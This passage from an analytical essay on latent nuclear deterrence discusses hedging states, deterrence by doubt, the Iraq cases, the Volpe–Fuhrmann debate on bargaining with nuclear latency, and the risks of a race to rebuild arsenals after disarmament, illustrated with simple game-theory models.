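| 12 | 28% | 0.78 | 22 |
| 24 | 8% | 0.62 | 5 |

If the attack is worth 30 to the attacker, the threat deters it only when *T* is below about 9.6 months. The chance that the hedger will be stopped weakens the threat more than the attacker's discounting does. If the attacker did not discount the future at all, the limit would rise only to 11.4 months, but if the monthly chance of being stopped fell from 10 to 5 per cent, it would rise to nearly 17 months. On these numbers, a hedger would do better to protect its plants than to persuade its enemies to give more weight to the future.

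The example assumes that the attacker makes the calculation at all, which Quinlan doubted. The risk of being stopped is also unlikely to stay at 10 per cent every month, since an enemy might bomb the plants on the first day or take the capital in the fifth week. But an attack might also strengthen the victim's determination and make it work faster. Nor is discounting smooth, because a leader who expects to leave office in a year may ignore anything that happens afterwards, and by then voters may no longer connect the enemy's bomb with the original attack. Finally, the formula assumes that the victim will accept the costs of building the weapon.

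The effect of delay also depends on which threat the state is making. Delay weakens the threat of a later nuclear attack less, because being hit by a bomb is terrible even after 18 months. If the state threatens only to own the weapon, the harm to the attacker is much smaller to begin with. If that harm were 40 instead of 100, the state would have to be within about 2.3 months of a bomb to deter the same attack. The example also assumes that the attacker feels completely safe holding back.

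### Deterrence by doubt

A state can avoid some of these problems if its opponent suspects that it already has a bomb. In the illustration, a state two years away from a bomb imposes an expected cost of only 5 on an attacker. But if the attacker puts the chance that a finished weapon exists at just over one in four, the expected cost exceeds 30 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Economists and political scientists call this deterrence by doubt. Fuhrmann applies the term only to states that have no bomb. He excludes Israel, which refuses to confirm or deny its arsenal, because practically everyone believes that the arsenal exists.

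His example is Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein's government began a crash programme to build a bomb within about six months. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition against Iraq, feared that Iraq might already have one and might use it on his troops as they crossed the desert. Colin Powell, the most senior US officer, later wrote that Saddam's nuclear drive was "hanging like a specter over the desert".

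The coalition attacked anyway, bombing from 17 January 1991 and sending in ground forces on 24 February. It freed Kuwait four days later, well before the crash programme was due to finish in April. The doubt may even have made things worse for Iraq, since one American war aim was to damage Iraq's ability to build nuclear weapons. The doubt was also rather uninformed, since the United States was surprised after the war by how large the programme had been, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured Iraqi records.

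The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), based partly on interviews with captured officials, reports that Saddam himself believed his weapons of mass destruction had kept the coalition from advancing further after it liberated Kuwait. He may have been partly right, but Iraq already had chemical weapons in 1991, so his belief is poor evidence that doubt about nuclear weapons in particular deters.

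### Why an unarmed state may refuse to prove it

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) built a mathematical model to explain why a country without a bomb might refuse inspections that could reassure enemies who fear it has one. A big power, A, is known to have advanced weapons. A small power, B, starts with none. B can invest in developing some, though the effort may fail, and A cannot see whether B has tried or succeeded. B then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, A decides whether to attack.

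Each side also knows something about itself that the other does not. A knows how much it would gain from attacking. B knows whether it is "normal" or "crazy" (a crazy B might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists). Inspectors can count weapons but cannot find out which type B is.

Suppose that A would gain *a* by attacking an unarmed B. If B is armed, A loses a further *c* by attacking, but it loses *d* by leaving B alone, because of what might become of the weapons. A will therefore attack a B that it knows to be unarmed whenever *a* is above zero, and a B that it knows to be armed only when *a* is above *c* − *d*. Doves, for whom *a* is negative, never attack. Hawks, for whom *a* is above *c* − *d*, always do. Opportunists, for whom *a* is between zero and *c* − *d*, attack only if they think they can do it safely.

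This explains the refusal. If an unarmed B lets the inspectors in, it gains nothing from the doves, who would have left it alone, or from the hawks, who will attack regardless. It merely tells the opportunists that the coast is clear. If B keeps A guessing, and A puts the chance that B is armed at *p*, A attacks only when

*a* > *p*(*c* − *d*),

so the doubt holds back the less eager opportunists.

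If armed states always showed their weapons, refusing to do so would reveal that a state had none. In the model, however, armed states also have a reason to refuse. A may take a display of weapons as a sign that B is crazy, and for a crazy B, *d* is larger than *c*, so the weapons become a reason to attack. The bluff also works only if some countries in B's position do arm. If none ever did, *p* in the formula would be zero and the doubt would deter nobody.

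Baliga and Sjöström conclude from this that forced inspections can lead to more bombs. If B's weapons will always come to light, B has a strong motive to acquire them, since it can no longer rely on A's doubt to deter an attack. The effect depends on what the weapons cost. When they are so expensive that B would not arm even if A could see everything, inspections do no harm. When they are cheap, B will probably arm anyway, and an opportunistic A would rather know. At some intermediate costs, every kind of A is better off not knowing. B may not benefit from A's ignorance, because the keener opportunists will sometimes attack an armed B that they would have left alone if they had seen its weapons.

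In the model, A can also send a message before B decides whether to arm. In one outcome, opportunists demand inspections, while hawks and doves both send conciliatory messages because neither has any use for what inspections would reveal and both want B to stay unarmed. These messages reassure B only if hawks are rare enough relative to doves.

Real programmes advance in steps, and Baliga and Sjöström concede that a state partway through may be the most tempting target. Many states also have more than one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to attack before it becomes strong. Many people saw Saddam in roughly this position before 2003, between Iran and the United States.

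### Iraq in 2003

Baliga and Sjöström wrote with Iraq in mind. The usual explanation of the 2003 war at the time was that Saddam had bluffed. *What Was Saddam Thinking?* (2006), a post on the blog Opinio Juris summarizing a study for the Pentagon, outlines this account. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but Saddam wanted others in the region to think it did. In the last months before the invasion, he decided the bluff was too dangerous and began to cooperate fully with inspectors, but he had lied so often that nobody believed him.

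Later research in the Iraqi archives has badly undermined this account. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of internal records. The Iraqi general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later took it back, saying that Western media reports had influenced him and that Saddam "never signaled the existence of WMD". Iraq had been telling the world for a decade that it had no such weapons. In the late 1990s Saddam told a closed meeting of his leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

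*Sanctions with Inspectors* suggests that Saddam did not prove he had disarmed because he feared the inspectors' sponsors, not Iran. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons, along with much of the evidence that it had ever had them, and tried to admit only what the inspectors already knew. Each later admission made it look more dishonest. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the resulting trap, in which neither further revelations nor continued denial would get the sanctions lifted. The inspectors also wanted access to the Special Security Organization, which had run the deception and protected Saddam from coups. Helfont notes that US intelligence had penetrated the inspections and was working to overthrow him.

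The archive evidence seems stronger than the interviews behind the older account, since captured officials had reasons to shift blame, and it makes Iraq a poor example of a deliberate bluff. But whether or not Saddam wanted others to doubt that Iraq had disarmed, their doubt did not protect him. Scholars disagree about why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which holds that Washington feared Iraq's supposed weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva sides with the security school and argues that the main motive was to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

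In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, the security school holds that the United States thought Iraq was "crazy", so each new suspicion about its weapons made an attack look more urgent. If the hegemony school is right, the United States was closer to a "hawk" and would probably have attacked even if Iraq had proved it was unarmed. Doubt about weapons deters "opportunists", and the United States was not one on either account.

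## When the threat to build, and the promise not to, are believed

A hedger needs its opponents to believe that it will build a bomb if they attack and refrain if they leave it alone. This is harder than convincing them that it has no banned weapons, and few governments believed Iraq when it said so before 2003. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann sets three conditions under which latent deterrence can work. Other governments must know that the state can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the dispute must matter greatly to the state, and the state must show that it has not already decided to build a bomb. He thinks every form of latent deterrence needs the first two conditions. The third is essential only to deterrence by proliferation, in which the state threatens only to build a bomb, though it makes the other forms less dangerous.

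### Plants that other governments know about

An enrichment or reprocessing plant shortens the delay that weakens latent threats. Countries have needed about six years on average to show that they could make either technology work, and ten to produce significant amounts of fissile material. Eighteen have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at great speed, and only seven have succeeded. A state with a working plant has already done this work, so its opponent has less time to stop it from building a bomb and less reason to dismiss the bomb as a distant problem.

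Today a highly industrialised country that made a bomb its top priority might build one in under a year, even without already having such a plant. Fuhrmann argues that it would still deter less than a country that has one, and compares Argentina with Belgium in the early 1980s. He thinks that if both had rushed to build a bomb, the race would have been close and Belgium could have won. But Argentina was working on fissile material, and in November 1983 the head of its atomic energy commission announced that it had enriched uranium at a pilot plant in Pilcaniyeu. Other governments worried about an Argentine bomb. Fuhrmann finds no sign that anybody worried about a Belgian one, although the CIA had considered the possibility in 1958, around the time Belgium agreed to host a reprocessing plant, which closed in 1974.

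The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries differed in other ways. Argentina had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its military rulers had just fought a war with Britain. Belgium was a quiet member of NATO. Foreign governments would probably have worried more about Argentina even if neither country had been enriching uranium.

A plant can also make the threat more believable because it is expensive. Any leader can give a speech about nuclear weapons, but a government that spends heavily on a plant and angers its allies probably wants to keep the option open. Economists call this a costly signal. The signal is less clear when the country has a good civilian reason to build the plant. Japan, for example, has little oil or coal and wanted to reuse its spent fuel to depend less on imports.

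Enrichment and reprocessing plants also make a country harder to disarm by force. By the time it is enriching or reprocessing, it usually has many sites, and people who could build another plant in secret. Brazil, for example, has nine fuel-cycle facilities and six reactors, spread over four states. Before Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, Israeli officials were confident that this one site was the whole programme, but nobody could be so sure about a country that makes its own centrifuges. Centrifuges are also fairly easy to move or hide. On the eve of the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried centrifuge components in his garden. These difficulties may discourage an attacker, but they did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing Iran's enrichment plants in 2025.

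### Stakes high enough to justify a bomb

Building a bomb harms the hedger too, so opponents will believe the threat only if they are about to do the hedger greater harm. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, Japan sent up fighters, but expecting it to build a bomb in response would have been absurd.

A serious attack can convince a government that future safety justifies the sacrifices needed to build nuclear weapons. It can also rouse the public and provide a reason to leave treaties that forbid building them. China pushed hard for the bomb after its confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in 1954 and 1955. India began work on nuclear explosives after it lost a border war to China in 1962 and China tested a bomb in 1964.

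During the Falklands war, US National Security Council staff predicted in a memorandum that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine nuclear weapons capability "virtually guaranteed". Argentina lost and never built a bomb. A mistaken prediction like this can help a hedging state, because deterrence depends on what others expect that state to do. But this prediction came from US officials, and Britain, which had more at stake, went on to retake the islands.

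### Restraint and its price

In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) calls a nuclear programme unrestrained when the leadership has decided to develop the bomb, the project is a high national priority with broad support at home, and nobody intends to reverse course. The Manhattan Project and Iraq's programme in the 1980s were both unrestrained in this sense. Any other programme counts as restrained, even if its leaders consider building a bomb. A state can demonstrate restraint by joining and obeying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by not working on explosives or preparing a test site.

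Restraint makes deterrence by proliferation possible because the opponent stands to lose that restraint. It also weakens the case for a preventive attack. When Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that the alternative was to sit by while Iraq made atomic bombs. A government that expects its rival to stay unarmed cannot make that argument, and it has less reason to build its own bomb.

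Restraint weakens deterrence by doubt because it removes an enemy's doubt about whether the state already has a weapon. A dash for the bomb increases that doubt. In the early 1990s the CIA put the chance that North Korea already had one or two weapons at about even, and Fuhrmann thinks this may have influenced some US officials as they considered an attack in 1994. But a dash also gives an enemy a reason to strike early if it feels sure that the weapon is not finished.

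| | Restrained programme | Dash for the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | Possible | Unlikely, because the opponent expects a bomb anyway |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | Possible | Possible |
| Deterrence by doubt | Unlikely | Possible |
| Preventive attacks and arms races | Less likely | More likely |

Restraint may not calm a rival that is arming against someone else. North Korea probably knew that its first nuclear test, in 2006, would make South Korea more interested in having a bomb. It tested anyway because it was more afraid of the United States, and no South Korean promise could have changed that.

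### How much latency is best for bargaining

Fuhrmann expects a state to gain more influence the closer it gets to a bomb, provided that it stays restrained. Tristan Volpe, a political scientist who studies compellence, disagrees. In *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), his doctoral dissertation, and *Atomic Leverage* (2017), he argues that a state trying to extract concessions does best with a moderate amount of latency. Nobody believes its threat to build a bomb if it has too little latency, or its promise to stop if it has too much. The best point, which he calls the sweet spot, comes when a state has just become able to produce fissile material.

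The algebra of deterrence shows why. Suppose that giving in would cost the target *D* and that a new nuclear state would cost it *C*. It puts the chance that the other side builds the bomb at *p* if it refuses and at *q* if it gives in. It should then concede only when

*D* < (*p* − *q*)*C*.

In an invented example, *p* might be 10 per cent and *q* 5 per cent for a state with no plant, 50 and 10 for a state with its first plant, and 90 and 70 for a state with enough material for a bomb. If *C* is 100, the most that each could extract is worth 5, 40 and 20 respectively. The state with enough material is the most likely to build a bomb, but it has only half the bargaining power of the state with its first plant.

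Volpe gives two reasons why *q* rises as a programme grows. The target demands more proof, such as the removal of machines and closer inspection, because a state near the bomb could finish it before anyone responded. The programme also becomes more valuable at home, so leaders are less willing to give it up. A state can still make its promise believable by making it painful to break. It can accept limits that lengthen its path to a bomb, rely on foreign fuel that suppliers would cut off, or leave its plants above ground where an enemy could bomb them. Volpe's last suggestion conflicts with the advice of Fuhrmann, who values plants that would survive an attack because they make the threat to build stronger.

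### Japan and the Pacific islands

Japan is a good test of the theory because it made much the same demand twice, with different amounts of latency. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi asked the United States to return Okinawa and the Bonin Islands, which it had held since the Second World War. He also told his cabinet that nothing ruled out nuclear weapons for self-defence. But Japan's nuclear programme was only a year old and depended almost wholly on foreign help. Volpe found no public evidence that the Eisenhower administration worried about a Japanese bomb. Kishi got an explicit American commitment to defend Japan in the treaty of 1960, but he did not get the islands back.

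Eisaku Sato became prime minister in November 1964, a month after China's first nuclear test. By then Japanese scientists had separated small amounts of plutonium, and the country had decided to build a commercial reprocessing plant. In 1965 American officials estimated that Japan could test a device as early as 1971. Sato told the US ambassador privately that Japan could easily build nuclear weapons. He was more careful at the White House in January 1965. He asked for the islands, said that some might say Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did, and quickly added that this was not Japan's policy.

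Sato gained nothing that time. But in November 1967 President Johnson agreed to return the Bonins, and Sato gave him little in exchange. Japan did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it opened for signature in 1968. In November 1969 President Nixon agreed to return Okinawa, and Volpe interprets Japan's signing of the treaty in 1970 as what it gave in return.

The sequence fits the theory, and there is some direct evidence for it. In January 1969 US intelligence analysts warned that failure over Okinawa might push Japan to seriously consider nuclear arms. But it is hard to tell how much Sato's hints added to other pressures. The US embassy in Tokyo had already reported in 1967 that American policy on the islands was close to its limits. The Americans mainly wanted to keep their bases. Pentagon civilians thought the Bonins had little or no military value, and Defense Secretary Robert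 McNamara told Sato that Okinawa and the islands around it were bound to return to Japan.

The timing is also a problem. Volpe places the sweet spot at the ability to run an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but Japan began building its large plant in 1971 and opened it in 1977, well after the bargain. He counts Japan as reaching the sweet spot in the mid-1960s because it was very likely to succeed. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory easier to confirm, since an analyst can decide afterwards which countries' plans were likely enough to count.

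### North Korea's fuel oil

By 1991 North Korea had nearly finished a large reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and in 1993 it offered to forgo nuclear weapons if its enemy, the United States, made economic and political concessions. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production, and the United States arranged deliveries of fuel oil and promised two power reactors. Volpe contrasts this with 2007, when North Korea had tested a bomb and was reluctant to disable its programme. In his view, North Korea would by then have had to give up too much to make its promise believable.

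If North Korea already had a weapon or two in the early 1990s, as the CIA thought it might, it struck its best bargain well past the sweet spot. The United States believed North Korea's promise enough to make a deal, but the promise did not last. In 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret enrichment programme.

### Can an advanced state still reassure?

Fuhrmann replies to Volpe that treaties and inspections can still signal restraint when a state is close to a bomb. His best evidence is Japan, which can now produce fissile material on a large scale. Fuhrmann says nobody thinks it is racing to a bomb. If more latency always made promises not to build a bomb less believable, Japan would be among the least trusted countries.

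But Japan ratified the treaty in 1976, a year before its reprocessing plant opened, and built up its capacity under inspection. It made the promise when doing so still required little sacrifice. A state that tries to win trust only after it has a stockpile has a harder task. Even on that case, Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree less than they first appear to. Volpe accepts that an advanced state can reassure others if it is willing to make large concessions up front for modest rewards, and Fuhrmann admits that non-proliferation agreements are an imperfect guide to intentions.

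Volpe and Fuhrmann are also partly answering different questions. A state that wants to deter an invasion asks its enemy only to do nothing, so the enemy may have to give up little. A state that wants territory or aid is asking for more, so the other side will want a better guarantee in return. Volpe's later book, *Leveraging Latency*, adds a study of West Germany to his earlier cases, but its theory is still about bargaining. It seems quite possible that Volpe is right about extracting concessions and Fuhrmann about preventing attacks.

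### Using latency on a protector

Sato was bargaining with the United States, Japan's protector. The United States has reasons to give in to an ally that might build a bomb, because an allied bomb would reduce American control over events and could drag the country into a nuclear crisis. In 1973 Spain, which had not yet joined NATO, showed Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build a weapon quickly. Fuhrmann interprets this as a message that Washington should do more to protect Spain.

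South Korea's attempt went badly. In the early 1970s it sought the means to produce plutonium, which Volpe explains as an effort to keep US troops from leaving. It arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which was meant for civilian use but would have made a bomb easier to build. In 1975 the US ambassador, Richard Sneider, urged Washington to make it "indelibly clear" that the whole security and political relationship was at stake, including military aid that Congress might cut. South Korea cancelled the contract.

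Volpe's explanation is that South Korea had a contract but no plant, so the United States could still stop the project. That is plausible, though Japan's plant, also based on a French design, existed only on paper when Sato began to bargain. Japan had more reactors and trained people than South Korea, and had already separated some plutonium. It also bargained before India's 1974 nuclear test, after which supplier countries became much stricter about reprocessing. The episode also shows a weakness in any threat against a protector. South Korea wanted to keep American protection, so the United States could respond by threatening to withdraw it.

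### The debates of 2025 and 2026

Doubts about American protection have brought such threats back. On 7 March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said it was time to "reach for opportunities related to nuclear weapons", and South Korean leaders were publicly calling for their country to consider nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann interpreted these statements mostly as pressure on Washington to renew its commitments rather than a decision to arm. He thought Poland's prospects were bleak because it has no enrichment or reprocessing capability.

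South Korea is better placed, but it has only ever enriched and reprocessed on a laboratory scale, which in Fuhrmann's analysis helps much less than a large plant. That may change, because in a joint fact sheet of November 2025 the United States reversed its 1975 position and backed a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to US law and the two countries' existing nuclear agreement. A plant would shorten South Korea's path to a bomb, but by Fuhrmann's reasoning it would be weaker evidence of the country's resolve if Seoul did not have to defy anyone to build it.

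Saudi Arabia, a US partner without a defence treaty, has acted similarly. In 2015 it promised to match Iran's enrichment capacity. According to Volpe, it hoped to get a formal treaty and conventional weapons. According to Shahid's *The Return of Nuclear Hedging* (2026), the civil nuclear agreement Saudi Arabia signed with the United States in 2026 gives it a path to enriching uranium at home.

Japan would have difficulty using the threat to build a bomb as leverage over Washington, because President Trump has in the past endorsed the idea and the threat only works on a government that objects. Fuhrmann therefore thinks Japan's latency may work better on China and North Korea. American officials have themselves used it to press China. As vice president, Joe Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea.

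In Europe, Germany and the Netherlands have large enrichment plants. Belgium, Italy, Norway and Spain used to run enrichment or reprocessing facilities, and Fuhrmann thinks they could regain that capability fairly quickly, while the Baltic states have little hope of a latent deterrent soon. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, published in August, Fuhrmann (2026) still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed, because all three can make fissile material and few observers, if any, suspect them of building a bomb.

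This judgement seems right about their promises but somewhat overstates the credibility of their threats. The German and Dutch enrichment plants belong to Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, so neither government could turn its plant to military use without quarrelling with its partners. Germany has also phased out nuclear power since the Fukushima accident of 2011. Other countries can easily believe that it will not build a bomb if left alone, but Russia may find it harder to believe that Germany would build one under pressure, unless the danger were very grave.

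## Why disarmed rivals might race to rebuild

Schell expected disarmed powers not to rebuild their arsenals, because each would know that the others could follow. His critics expect that in a serious crisis these powers would all hurry to rebuild. In a paper for Michael May's edited volume *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus* (2008), Quinlan warned of a "competitive rush to rearm" if advanced countries fought over vital interests.

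The critics make four claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. They say that the first country to rearm would have a temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons, and that even a few weapons would give it great power because no other country would have any. They also say that factories would be tempting targets, and that a race between two countries would draw in more.

### The advantage of going first

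Schelling wrote about deterrence under total disarmament as early as 1962. He returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), after four prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, had revived the goal of abolition. He complained that hardly anyone had asked what would happen if a major war broke out. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet by 1945 the United States had invented, built and used them. In another such war, nobody would need to invent them. Every responsible government would have to assume that the others would start rebuilding as soon as war looked likely, so it would start too.

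Schelling thought the winner of this race might bomb its enemy's nuclear plants and demand surrender while it kept building weapons. It might instead threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let in teams to find and wreck those plants, or it might strike at the enemy's leaders. It could call any of these actions self-defence. To be ready, ten or more countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of targets, and every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

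Kahn had similar fears in 1960, although he liked the idea of a mobilization base behind an existing arsenal. As Ford recounts, Kahn saw a rearmament race as a "mobilization war", in which the side that mobilized best over a short period could dominate the other. He also thought the side in the lead might attack, because eliminating its opponent was the surest way to end the arms race before a new balance of terror formed, and it could tell itself that it was doing the world "a great public service".

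The usual historical model for such a race is the summer of 1914. Germany planned to win important victories before Russia's larger army was ready, so once one power mobilised, the others could hardly wait. In *Arms and Influence*, quoted on the blog Isegoria (2026), Schelling describes how railways and army reserves made mobilisation both hard and dangerous to stop. Rebuilding nuclear weapons might work the same way, since a country that paused halfway would risk finishing after its rivals.

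Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that nuclear weapons generally kept the peace, rejected Schell's slogan about factories deterring factories. He wrote in Mazarr's 1997 book that only the products of factories can deter. When both sides have weapons that would survive an attack, neither gains much by moving first, but Waltz expected virtual arsenals to bring back the temptation to do so. He also worried about a "Hamburg grab", a Cold War scenario in which an aggressor seizes a city before its opponents have mobilised. Once the opponents had rebuilt their weapons, they would have to threaten nuclear war to recover one city, and the aggressor might not believe them.

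Schell relied on the victims' ability to rebuild. Mazarr added that countries racing to rebuild were very unlikely to adopt a doctrine of firing their weapons as they assembled them. Ford reasonably questions this confidence, since a peacetime doctrine would hardly restrain a government that was losing a war and had a lead of a few weeks. Bruce Blair thought that the first rebuilt weapons would steady the crisis and act as "ballast" while countries prepared the rest. But as Ford points out, Blair thereby concedes much of the argument, because if a few ready weapons make a crisis safer, it is hard to see why rivals should enter one with none.

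### The race as a game

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when fear alone can start a race. Two disarmed rivals each decide whether to hold (stay disarmed) or rearm, and neither can see the other's choice in time to respond. The table gives one rival's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds | Rival rearms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 0 |
| Rearm | 6 | 4 |

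Here rearming alone is worth less to a country than mutual restraint, as Schell supposed, so neither country wants to rearm if it is sure the other will not. But the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while its rival rearms. If it puts the chance that its rival will hold back at *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to it and rearming is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore better if *p* is above 50 per cent.

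In a crisis, a monopoly may be worth more, because it could decide a war. If rearming alone pays *L*, the country needs *p* to be at least

4 / (14 − *L*).

When *L* rises from 6 to 9, the required confidence rises from 50 to 80 per cent. At 10, the country would need to be certain, and at 12, rearming is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Below 10, the situation is what game theorists call a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Countries can then avoid a race by reassuring each other, for example through inspections. Above 10, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides rearm even though both would be better off if neither did. Reassurance does not help in that case, and to avoid a race they have to make a monopoly less valuable.

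Small doubts can add up even in a stag hunt. Suppose that *L* is 9 and that a country sees a 15 per cent chance that its rival wants a monopoly and will rearm regardless. It is still 85 per cent confident that the rival will stay disarmed, which is enough for it to stay disarmed too. But it may also see a 10 per cent chance that a peaceful rival will rearm out of fear. Its confidence then falls to 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77 per cent, and it rearms. If the rival reasons the same way, the two countries end up in a race even though both wanted to stay disarmed.

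Acton's central question in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016) is under what conditions states would have little incentive to rearm merely because an adversary might. He also observes that the case for virtual abolition draws on the same self-help reasoning that sceptics normally use against disarmament.

In the game, if an assured ability to catch up raises the payoff of being left behind from 0 to 3, the confidence needed in the crisis with *L* at 9 drops from 80 to 50 per cent. With *L* at 12, that ability changes nothing unless it also reduces what the leader can gain. This partly supports Schell, because a dependable response makes restraint safer in many crises, though perhaps not in a war that one side is about to lose.

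The game also assumes that both countries prefer a disarmed world. Ford notes that some may want nuclear weapons for prestige, or to hold off a neighbour with a much stronger army. Charles Glaser, a political scientist who wrote another paper in May's volume, suggests that Pakistan might feel safer if both it and India had nuclear weapons than if neither did. A threat to rebuild in response would not deter a country that prefers both sides to be armed.

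### How long a monopoly would last

The first country's monopoly lasts as long as its rival takes to detect the work and decide to respond, plus any difference in building time. Suppose, only as an illustration, that the first country needs 60 days to build a weapon and its rival needs 90. The rival takes 20 days to detect the work and decide to respond. The first country has a weapon on day 60 and the rival on day 110, so the monopoly lasts 50 days.

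A worried government might want faster factories, but if both countries cut their building time by 30 days, the monopoly still lasts 50 days, from day 30 to day 80. The period between the rival's decision to respond and the leader's first weapon shrinks from 40 days to 10, which leaves little time for diplomacy or for stopping the leader by other means.

| Case | Leader's building time | Rival's building time | Delay | Monopoly | Warning left |
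|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 days | 90 days | 20 days | 50 days | 40 days |
| Both 30 days faster | 30 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Equal factories | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Quicker response | 60 | 90 | 5 | 35 | 55 |
| Slower country starts | 90 | 60 | 20 | None | 70 |

In the last case the rival finishes ten days before the country that started the race. A slow builder therefore cannot win by cheating openly, and it has a strong motive to hide some finished parts.

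Glaser also wants rearmament to be slow for everyone, because that makes a head start worth less. On the earlier figures for American plans, a country that could rebuild 1,000 weapons in six months at an even pace, as in the faster versions of the RAND scheme, would add about 280 during a 50-day monopoly. At 80 pits a year, it would add about 11. The RAND scheme needed fast factories to answer a violator, but such factories would also give a violator a bigger lead.

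Countries could shorten the monopoly by agreeing to keep their building times equal, but they would start from very different positions. Ford cites a 2010 paper in which Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin point out that Russia, which remakes its warheads regularly, can probably produce far more pits a year than the United States. Mazarr feared that dictatorships might also be quicker, because no legislature or pressure group could hold them up. To enforce a common speed, governments would have to reveal secret warhead designs and military procedures to each other. Ford expects them to compete over methods of rebuilding instead, which would continue the arms race after disarmament, and some might cut corners on safety.

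The delay in responding would depend on politicians as well as inspectors. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, warned that governments tend to overlook violations when admitting them would force hard choices. He cited Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Versailles treaty between the wars, and American officials who ignored Chinese exports of weapons technology in the 1990s. In a disarmed world the choice would be harder still. Peter Wilson of RAND wondered what US president would restart production if doing so might set off global rearmament.

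Michael O'Hanlon (2012) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wanted any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to include clear rules for when major powers could consider rearming after a violation. Such rules could prevent weeks of argument, but they might also make a race to rebuild more likely after a minor or mistaken accusation, because each government would know that the others were now allowed to start rebuilding.

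### What a few weapons could do

Fifty hidden weapons make almost no difference when two countries each have thousands, but they are an overwhelming lead when everyone else has none. Kahn concluded that complete disarmament would work only if there were no violations at all, which he thought very unlikely. He preferred to leave arsenals large enough that some cheating would matter little.

A country that had secretly kept a few finished bombs would also have a head start, because it could reveal them on the first day of a crisis while its rival still needed 90 days to build one. Schelling remarked that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. Glaser cites the physicist Steve Fetter, who estimated in 1996 that states would probably be uncertain by 5 per cent about how much fissile material they themselves had produced. Foreign inspectors would probably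 know less. Five per cent was enough for about 5,000 weapons for the United States and Russia, about 100 for Britain, France or China, and about five for Israel or India.

Some supporters of disarmament think that this uncertainty would deter cheating, because a country planning to break out could not rule out that its rival had hidden weapons too. Glaser finds this unconvincing because a government that feared its rival would want to be sure of its own deterrent, and would worry that the rival was willing to gamble. In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), a reply to Schelling for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Alex Bollfrass argues that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material. That would narrow the problem to the two countries with the largest arsenals to account for.

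Bollfrass's main objection is that a few nuclear weapons cannot win a war. Drawing on Ward Wilson, he argues that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, and that destroying cities has never won wars. In the American Civil War, Union forces burned Atlanta and captured the Confederate capital, but the war ended only when they had surrounded the Confederate armies. He also expects governments to weigh the costs before rebuilding. Those that had agreed to disarm would already have decided that a few bombs were not worth much.

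This answers only part of Schelling's case. The winner of his race would use its first weapons against the enemy's nuclear plants, or threaten to, and would need only to keep the enemy from building bombs while building more of its own. But it would have to know where all the plants were, and its first, untested weapons would have to work. Meanwhile, the enemy's army could go on fighting.

The only nuclear monopoly so far lasted four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States did not use it to attack the Soviet programme, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. A 50-day monopoly could easily go unused too. But the two countries were not at war with each other, and most American officials expected the Soviet bomb to come later than it did. A government that gained a monopoly during a desperate war, and knew the monopoly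 would soon end, would be under much more pressure to use it. Schelling recalls that people still speculate about whether, if Germany had not already surrendered, the United States should have dropped a bomb on Berlin and then demanded that Germany admit inspectors to destroy its nuclear establishment.

### Factories as targets

A country could prevent a rebuilding race by destroying its rival's ability to rebuild. The United States spent decades learning to protect its missiles by spreading them out. Schelling called storing missiles and warheads separately "a perverse kind" of dispersal because it gives an enemy several ways to disable each weapon.

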